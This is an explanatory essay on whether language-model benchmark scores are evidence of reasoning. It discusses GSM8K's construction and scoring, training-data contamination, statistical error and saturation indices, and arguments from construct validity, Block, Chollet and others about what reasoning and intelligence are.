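# Can benchmark scores be trusted as measures of reasoning in language models?

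## What a benchmark score is and what it is used to claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models. Reasoning benchmarks mostly consist of questions whose answers a program can check, such as school mathematics problems, logic puzzles, science exam questions and short programming tasks. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers often take a high score as a sign that the model can reason, or even that it has general intelligence.

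Two problems cast doubt on benchmark scores as measures of reasoning. Many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers have also found test questions, or close equivalents, in models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether models have mastered a saturated test or memorised it.

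### Language models and their training

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of parameters.

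Language models are trained in stages, and test questions can get into the training data at any stage. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for one family of models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it text from the web. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The institute then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included some worked reasoning.

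Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something that answers requests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction, but on pairs of a prompt and a good response. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a fixed rule checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This last method needs problems with checkable answers, which benchmark designers also look for.

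Models now usually write out their working before they answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the answer. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When the prompt included a sample solution with its steps written out, the model worked out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. They also ran two controls. In one, the model printed a row of dots in place of the steps, which allowed extra computation but had no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. In both, accuracy was about the same as when the model answered at once. So writing the steps before the answer seems to help the model reach it, though Wei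 and colleagues left open how fully the steps reflect the computation behind an answer. Researchers in 2022 got a chain of thought by prompting for it, but developers have since trained models such as Olmo 3 Think to produce one by default.

### GSM8K, from question to mark

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), the running example here, is a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in October 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built it because the largest models of the time wrote fluently but failed at multi-step arithmetic, where one mistake ruins the solution. They also wanted to test "verifiers", separate models that grade candidate solutions. At the time, OpenAI reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the data set and that its own system scored 55%. By June 2024, developers of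 the top models were reporting more than 95%, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI then helped scale up the work. Contractors could start from seed questions generated by the language model GPT-3 or invent their own. OpenAI told them not to reuse settings or templates, because a model can pass a test full of near-identical problems by learning the template. It checked for reuse by computing similarity scores between problems. Other workers then solved every problem again, and OpenAI fixed or dropped any where the answers differed. A further check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. If that rate holds for the test questions, about 22 of them are faulty or ambiguous.

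The data set's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps and needs nothing beyond addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one of them, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold in the two months together. The stored solution runs:

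- May: 48 / 2 = 24 clips.
- April and May: 48 + 24 = 72 clips.
- Final line: #### 72

The four hash marks let a program find the answer. Code from Oumi, which makes software for training models, extracts the number after them and deletes any commas. In the usual procedure, which Zhang and colleagues followed, the prompt contains five worked problems from the training portion, followed by the test question. The model's reply is less predictable than the stored answer, so the program takes the last number in the reply and compares it with the stored one. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and the score is the average.

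Small choices in this procedure change scores. Zhang and colleagues found that some correct answers were marked wrong because they were in an unexpected format, and they raised the reply limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some models ran out of room mid-solution. EvalScope, a newer testing program, prompts the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The prompts, tools, number of attempts and software make up the test setup, or harness, and comparing two GSM8K scores is safe only when the setups match.

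The score depends only on the final number, so a bare "72" recalled from some web page counts as much as a full derivation. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In an early check, Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K solutions by LaMDA, a Google model, and found sound reasoning in all but two. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a model to give the answer directly, without steps, and its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Such a drop would be unlikely if the model had been recalling stored answers. Both results are evidence against luck and bare recall in those models, but they leave the question open for later ones, because a model can also recall a sound solution with all its steps.

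### Keeping the test apart from the training data

A model's score on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is used to estimate how well it would do on the unlimited number of similar problems that could be written. The estimate is sound only if the model has not seen the test problems before. Machine learning researchers have long handled this by fitting a model on one part of the data and testing it on the other. If a model learns only from GSM8K's training portion, keeping the two parts separate just requires tracking which problems belong to which.

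Training on a large share of the web makes it much harder to keep test problems out of the training data. Developers automatically gather more text than anyone can read, from the same sites on which benchmarks circulate. GSM8K is public, and people reprint its problems in papers, tutorials and manuals. EvalScope's documentation, for example, includes the full solution to a problem about a seller of duck eggs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an early attempt to detect such leaks. OpenAI's researchers flagged a test example as potentially leaked if it shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining data. Training collections have since grown by a factor of thousands, as Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Some developers now compare meaning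 as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports such a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's. Checking trillions of training tokens this way would be a far larger task.

The kind of overlap matters. If Natalia's problem is on the test and a training document contains it word for word, the model may produce 72 by recalling that document, which is memorisation in the strict sense. Now suppose that the training data instead contain a problem about a baker who sells 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. A search for shared runs of words will miss it, yet anyone who has learned to solve it can solve Natalia's. The baker problem is a semantic duplicate, which Spiesberger and colleagues define as a training item with the same logical core as the test item, so that learning to solve the first is enough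 to solve the second. In their example from MBPP, a test of short Python programs, one question requires a function that flattens a nested list (a list with further lists inside it), and the training data contained a function that did the same job with different code. They call contamination by such items soft contamination, and each of the standard filters they tried missed more than nine in ten of the duplicates they had found.

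Training on the same type of task can also raise a model's score, even if the training data contains no test questions. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate word problems in the style of GSM8K and trained a small model on them, and the model's score on the real test rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much such training distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by 19 percentage points on GSM8K at equal pretraining compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same mathematics data, about 600,000 examples, and the gap shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. The newer models had apparently just had more practice. The researchers do not regard this as malpractice, which seems reasonable,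 since schoolchildren prepare for exams in the same way. But it does mean that one model may outscore another only because it had more training on that type of task.

With GSM8K, a semantic duplicate is hard to tell from an ordinary practice problem, because so many problems require the same few operations. Testing the model on other benchmarks is one way to see how far a gain extends. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation when a gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

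### The standard error of a score

Even on a clean test, a score depends partly on which questions happened to get in. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimates how far the score may lie from the one the model would get on the whole pool. If the model answers a fraction *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

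$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Each mark is 0 or 1 and has variance *s*(1 − *s*). Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the same units as the score. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points on GSM8K's 1,319 questions and 2.2 points on a test of 100. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from about 93.8% to 96.2% on GSM8K and from 90.7% to 99.3% on the shorter test.

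The figure for 100 questions is rough because the method relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many independent draws. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method below a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero by this formula, although 20 questions are too few to show that it is always right.

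Comparisons are noisier than single scores. For two models near 95% on GSM8K, the standard error of the difference is about 0.85 points, so chance could account for a gap of up to about 1.7 points. Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question can reduce the noise. If their marks have a correlation of 0.5, chance could account for a gap of only up to about 1.2 points. The noise grows as accuracy moves towards 50%, and *evalci* (2026) warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. Related questions increase the noise further. MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 distinct problems. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error in one real case rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

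None of this arithmetic touches contamination. A model that had memorised all 1,319 answers would score 100% with a standard error of zero.

### From a score to a claim about intelligence

Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K. The most modest conclusion is that it answers these questions, meaning that in this setup it gave the stored answer to about 1,253 of the 1,319. The score is nearly sufficient evidence for that, whatever the training data contained. The only other requirements are a record of the setup and a reasonably accurate answer key.

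People usually cite a high benchmark score to claim that the model can reason through questions of that kind, meaning that it works from the facts in the problem to the answer and would do the same with a newly written problem. But a model could also score 95% by recalling its training data, so supporting the claim takes evidence beyond the score, such as accuracy on new questions of equal difficulty (Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 of them) or on old ones with their numbers and conditions changed. Practice on the task type doesn't refute the claim, since practice may be how the model acquired the ability. If accuracy collapsed once the names and numbers changed, that would be a serious problem for the claim.

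The boldest conclusion drawn from a benchmark score is that the model has general intelligence, meaning competence across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A test of four arithmetic operations in everyday settings can't support that conclusion by itself, however clean the data. OpenAI made a more careful claim in 2021, calling school mathematics an "ideal testbed" for producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones, which it considered key challenges on the way to "more general AI". To infer general intelligence from a score on such problems, one would have to show that the model solves them by reasoning and that this ability carries over to very different tasks. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and it is harder to establish for broader abilities.

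Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others. If researchers find the GSM8K test in a model's training data, the 95% score is only weak evidence of reasoning, but the model may still be able to reason, just as a pupil who saw the exam in advance may still know the subject.

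## Leaderboard records: how benchmarks have saturated

GSM8K scores rose from 55% in October 2021 to above 95% by June 2024, and this rise understates the improvement because the 2021 system had more help. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K's training problems and used a calculator for the arithmetic. In their verification method, the model also wrote many solutions to each problem, and a verifier chose which one to submit. By 2024, models usually needed only a few worked examples in the prompt and a single attempt at each problem.

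MATH is a set of competition problems released in March 2021. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the best score in the original MATH paper as 6.9%, by GPT-2. In its snapshot from late 2025, OpenAI's o3 leads with 99.2% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. The fifth-place model has 98.2%, or five fewer problems correct.

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in September 2020, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to nutrition, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the test's creators estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. By mid-2024, several leading models scored around 88%. In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models scored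 above 90%, and gave this as a reason for building a harder test. Some answers in MMLU's answer key are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test of 2,500 expert-written questions, was released in January 2025. Early scores were low partly because the organisers tried each candidate question on leading models and generally kept only those that the models got wrong. At launch GPT-4o scored about 3% and the strongest models about 9%, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. On 1 April 2025 the best score on the text-only questions was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Akhtar and colleagues' figures for late 2025 imply a top score of about 38%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 55.5% in *All evaluations*, a set of leaderboards from the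 independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

In September 2026 the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2%. Some of the rise from 55.5% may come from the choice of questions rather than better models. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. If the models had simply memorised published answers, their scores on the two halves might have been similar. The gap is only weak evidence against memorisation, since the knowledge questions may just be harder.

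A leaderboard record also depends on how much computation testers allow. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines nine tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Records can therefore rise because models use more computation as well as because models improve.

Testers respond to saturation by replacing tests or removing questions that models already solve. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MATH-500, the original HLE and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) as legacy evaluations. For CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, the company started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. Removing solved questions leaves more room for scores to rise, but the new scores are not directly comparable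 with the old ones.

### A saturation index, worked through

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation without relying on human scores, which are often missing or inconsistent. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling suggested by scores so far. They call it stagnation when the top scores cluster below that ceiling, and better models may end it. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

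Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in that gap. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the two scores as fractions and *n* the number of questions. The standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{n}$$

This is the usual formula for two independent scores, except that it uses an "effective" number of questions in place of the true one. The next step divides the gap by its standard error, and the last turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

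$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and the index *S* is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, *S* falls towards 0. The researchers call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the top model on GSM8K scores 97% and the fifth scores 95%. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, which gives an effective number of about 36. The standard error of the gap is then √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 36.3) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The 2-point gap is 0.44 standard errors, so the index is about 0.83, which counts as high saturation. With the true 1,319 questions, the standard error is only 0.76 points. The same gap is then 2.6 standard errors, and the index drops to about 0.001, in the lowest of the five bands.

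The researchers take the square root of the number of questions because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the actual number, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. Using the square root has some justification, because leaderboard scores also vary with prompts and software, and extra questions do not remove that variation. But the square root is a convention, not an estimate of that variation, and the results depend heavily on it. Using the actual number instead multiplies *R*² by √*n*, which raises the index to the power √*n*. The table applies this change to the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through.

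| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √*n* | Index with true *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The last column, by contrast, understates saturation. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.6 standard errors, well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. On MATH-500, the gap is 1.4 standard errors even with the true number of questions. Chance could explain a gap of that size, and most people would call the test saturated. The generous noise estimate and the strict cut-off cancel out for a test of about 116 questions. On larger tests, the index can be high even when an ordinary significance test would separate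 the first and fifth models. For example, the gap on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is 2.9 standard errors at its true size.

When ranking models on HLE, Scale Labs counts one model as better than another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On Scale AI's text-only leaderboard of April 2025, seven models with scores between 6.6% and 8.6% shared fourth place.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the second half of the definition doesn't affect the calculation. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions to limit contamination, has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this as stagnation.

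### What the survey of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, generally only those used in at least five reports. They then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties related to saturation for each benchmark, including its age, size, language, answer format and whether its test data were public.

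The researchers found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, with 14 in the very high band. That count depends on their use of the square root of the number of questions. When they used the actual number instead, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band. This change can only lower an index, so at most 25 benchmarks would still have high or very high saturation (the 14 from the very high band plus the 11 that did not change band), and probably far fewer. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

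In a regression on all the recorded factors, a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of the index. Age alone had a modest effect. Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is easy to get with nine kinds of predictor and only 60 benchmarks. The effect of size is partly built in, because the formula for the index includes the number of questions and always gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores.

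Several features expected to prevent saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though the researchers caution that age may still explain part of the difference.

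Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with public questions and tests with hidden ones. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, tests with hidden questions should saturate more slowly. They conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private tests would run from about 7% to 93%. This sample is too small to show that privacy makes no difference, although even one saturated test among the four would show that private tests can saturate.

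The snapshot is also a year old. It puts HLE in the low band, with an implied top score of about 38%, but the original HLE has since become a legacy test. It lists ARC-AGI as unsaturated despite long exposure, but models have since largely solved its first two versions.

### Four explanations for a saturated test

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself. Scores near the ceiling are a good result if the test is valid and models have mastered what it measures. But the same scores may come from memorisation, or from heavy practice on the same type of question. The test may also have too few questions to show real differences between models. That would explain why scores are close together rather than why they are high, so it can be true alongside any of the other explanations.

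A simple model shows why a rising score cannot separate mastery from memorisation. Let *r* be the fraction of newly written problems of the same kind that a model would solve, and *m* the fraction of the test problems whose answers it can recall. If the recalled problems are a random part of the test, the expected score is

$$s = m + (1 - m)\,r$$

A model that recalls no answers and solves 97% of new problems scores 97%. A model that solves only 55% of new problems, as OpenAI's system did in 2021, gets about the same score if it recalls the answers to 93.3% of the test, since 0.933 + 0.067 × 0.55 is about 0.97. The climb in scores from 55% to 97% could therefore come from a steady rise in *r*, the share of new problems solved, with *m*, the share of answers recalled, staying at zero, or from a rise in *m* as copies of GSM8K spread across the web, with *r* unchanged. Each score gives one equation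 with two unknowns. A sudden jump doesn't show which one changed, because it could come from a better training method or from a new batch of data that happened to contain the test.

Training aimed at the task also makes scores ambiguous, because it raises *r* itself. A model that reached 97% this way would solve 97% of new problems in GSM8K's style, but the leaderboard would not show whether it had improved at reasoning in general or only at this format.

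The age of a test doesn't explain why it is saturated either. An older test has had more time to leak into training data, developers have had more time to practise on similar questions, and models have had more time to improve for reasons unrelated to the test. All three would make older tests more likely to be saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues say their analysis does not identify the cause.

A test that looks saturated under the usual scoring can still reveal differences between models when scored another way. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, and the top five scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When a model had to answer every repeated try and close variant of a question correctly, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, which showed that they were neither tied nor reliable. Scores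 can also understate models' ability when the grading rejects correct answers, which was one of the problems behind the retirement of the programming test SWE-bench Verified.

The explanations lead to different predictions about questions outside the test. If models have mastered school mathematics, they should do about as well on new problems of equal difficulty and should also improve on related benchmarks. If they have memorised the test, they should do worse on the new problems. If they have practised narrowly, their gains should be limited to the benchmark's own type of question. If the test was too small, a larger set of similar questions should separate models that now appear tied. More than one explanation may be true of the same model. For example, a model might recall a tenth of a test, have practised heavily for the rest and still be good at mathematics.

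## Conceptual arguments: when a score counts as evidence of reasoning

Success on new questions would count against memorisation, but whether it would also be evidence of reasoning depends on what reasoning is and how a test score relates to an ability that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and the idea of construct validity comes from their work.

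### Construct validity in psychology

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished four kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they agree with another measure taken at about the same time. It has content validity if its questions are a systematic sample from a defined universe of questions. Construct validity matters when no outcome or universe of questions fully captures what the tester wants to measure. A construct, such as anxiety, is a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

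In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Anyone who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add a pattern of results that anxiety would produce but ambition would not: the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

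GSM8K has a fair claim to content validity, because Cobbe and colleagues described the kind of problem they wanted and had people write varied examples. But reasoning is a construct, so the evidence must also favor it over other explanations of the score, chiefly recall and narrow practice. One way to test this is to give the model a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability. As Cronbach and Meehl noted, though, if two tests that should agree do not, either test may be at fault, or the assumption that they measure the same ability may be wrong.

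### Five premises between a score and an ability

The argument from "95% on GSM8K" to "this model can reason" needs at least five premises, and each can fail separately.

1. *The score is accurate.* This fails if the answer key is wrong or the program rejects correct answers.
2. *The questions represent the wider class of problems.* Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict success with larger numbers.
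3. *The model worked the answers out.* This fails if it recalled them from training data.
4. *Working them out takes reasoning.* Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite a multiple-choice question about where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are. The answer is "populated areas", which a model could pick by word association.
5. *The ability extends to other kinds of problem.* This fails if the model has only learned the benchmark's own type of question.

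A claim about reasoning in general needs all five premises, while a claim about school mathematics needs only the first four. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 59% sure of all five, if the premises are independent. A perfect search for leaked questions would help test only one of them, that the model worked the answers out.

### Reasoning as a process or as an ability

Nwadike and colleagues hold that reasoning is a particular kind of process, which they describe as a search. The system starts from a problem *x*, applies an operation to reach an intermediate state, uses that state to choose the next operation, and stops when a condition *H* shows that it has reached the goal:

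$$s_1 = f_1(x),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\ \ldots,\ s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}), \qquad \text{stop when } H(x, s_k) = 1$$

The system has to choose which steps to take, and how many, based on what it has found so far, so a model that always wrote five steps would not qualify. They also argue that a transformer (the usual design for language models) cannot carry out a search of unlimited length while computing a single token, because it does a fixed amount of sequential computation per token. A chain of thought removes this limit, since the model can write down an intermediate result and then use it.

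They contrast reasoning with two easier ways to get a right answer, memorisation and comprehension. Memorisation is near-exact reproduction of text. For example, one MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" can hardly derive it. They use "comprehension" to mean learned association, as in the question about Sammy. They think practice can turn a reasoning task into a comprehension task. A model that has seen three problems like GSM8K's may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by pattern completion.

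This last step does not seem to follow. A bookkeeper who has solved 10,000 such problems still has to read the next one, pick the operations and notice when to stop, which is all the formal definition requires. Heavy practice makes pattern completion more likely but does not show that it occurred. The definition is also very broad, since Nwadike and colleagues list looking up a file on a computer as an example of search.

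Nwadike and colleagues propose judging models on their written working as well as their answers. Working is valid if its steps are correct and consistent. It is faithful if the model actually relied on it, which testers can probe by altering a step. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a tester could change the May figure from 24 to 30. A model that relies on its working should then answer 78 instead of 72. If it still answers 72, it may not have relied on its working, or it may have spotted the error. Neither check rules out recall, because a model can recall a valid solution and rely on each line of it. Critics object that written working is often unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues accept this and treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve. That is reasonable, but it means that working is good evidence only where someone has tested its faithfulness.

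The philosopher Ned Block defended the process view in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. His best-known example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a certain length. It converses like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

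The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, defends the ability view. He holds that a system reasons if it regularly draws reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the subjects people reason about, and does so in a way that goes beyond memorisation. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off, which assumes that the roll is lying on its side. He offers the exchange as an illustration, and bases his case on wider testing and on the argument that there is not enough training data in the world for models to answer mostly by copying. Some critics say that a system without the right mental states cannot reason. He replies that they are using the word in another sense.

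Rothschild's argument from quantity is strong for conversation in general but weak for any one benchmark. He says a model is not solving a reasoning problem when the prompt and the reply both occur in its training data as a single sequence. That is unlikely for a newly written question, but researchers fear it happens with GSM8K, whose problems and solutions are published.

The two views disagree more about definitions than about evidence. Neither counts verbatim recall as reasoning, and success on enough new cases is evidence about the process a model uses. For example, a word problem with four whole numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, has a trillion versions. At 50 tokens each, they would take up 50 trillion tokens, more than eight times the pretraining data of Olmo 3. A model that solved randomly chosen versions could not be looking them up. It might still have learned a formula for that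 one template, so the new cases also have to vary in structure and subject.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute. If so, even a perfect score on a clean test would not be evidence of reasoning. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that models do reason, by imitating thinking aloud and testing the paths this produces, but that the process is brittle because models lack the grounding and common sense that people have. Testers can at least look for this brittleness, for example by checking whether models fail after small changes to a question.

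### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can raise a system's skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system better at anything else. This problem affects even tests that have never leaked. He gave the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the action attached to it. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game, but it would generalise no better than before, because its rule for judging similarity never changes.

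He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and experience to reach a given level of skill, and if the tasks are less like those it has met before. Suppose two models with the same built-in knowledge both reach 95% on GSM8K, one after three practice problems and the other after 10,000. They would tie on a leaderboard, but the first would be far ahead on Chollet's measure. The measure is hard to apply to language models in practice, because nobody can say how much relevant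 experience several trillion tokens of web text contain. Chollet tried to address this with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to require only the basic knowledge that people have at birth or soon after. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Others dispute the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the only one. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) adds that a deployed system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero but may still be intelligent. This objection has some force, since a retired professor who learns nothing new can still reason. But a language model with fixed parameters can learn an unfamiliar task from instructions and examples in the prompt, so Chollet's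 measure would not necessarily give it a score of zero.

A more practical reply is that users may not care how a model got its skill. A company that wants its invoices checked has no reason to mind if the model trained on a million invoices. Chollet grants that task performance is the right measure when the task, as specified, is the end goal. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the test is then a work sample, and content validity is enough. This is a good reason to use the model, but it does not make the score evidence of reasoning, since a pocket calculator is useful too. The reply is also weaker for a general assistant, whose users bring tasks that no developer planned for. How much weaker depends on how many of those tasks are unlike the training data, which may be few for routine office work.

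### Whether a suite of tests can measure a general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that testing many tasks, to guard against developers targeting a single one, still does not produce a measure of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, and then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

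Raji and colleagues' two main cases were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. Of the eight tasks that Raji and colleagues describe, two concern single sentences, two similarity and paraphrase, and four inference. A model that does well on all eight has generalised across those tasks, which is much less than understanding language. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called this a milestone "toward general AI".

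Raji and colleagues reject the idea that adding more tests can fix a benchmark meant to measure general ability. They criticize GLUE, which was already a suite of tests, so size alone does not exempt today's larger suites. But their argument combines several criticisms, and some apply to the newer suites better than others.

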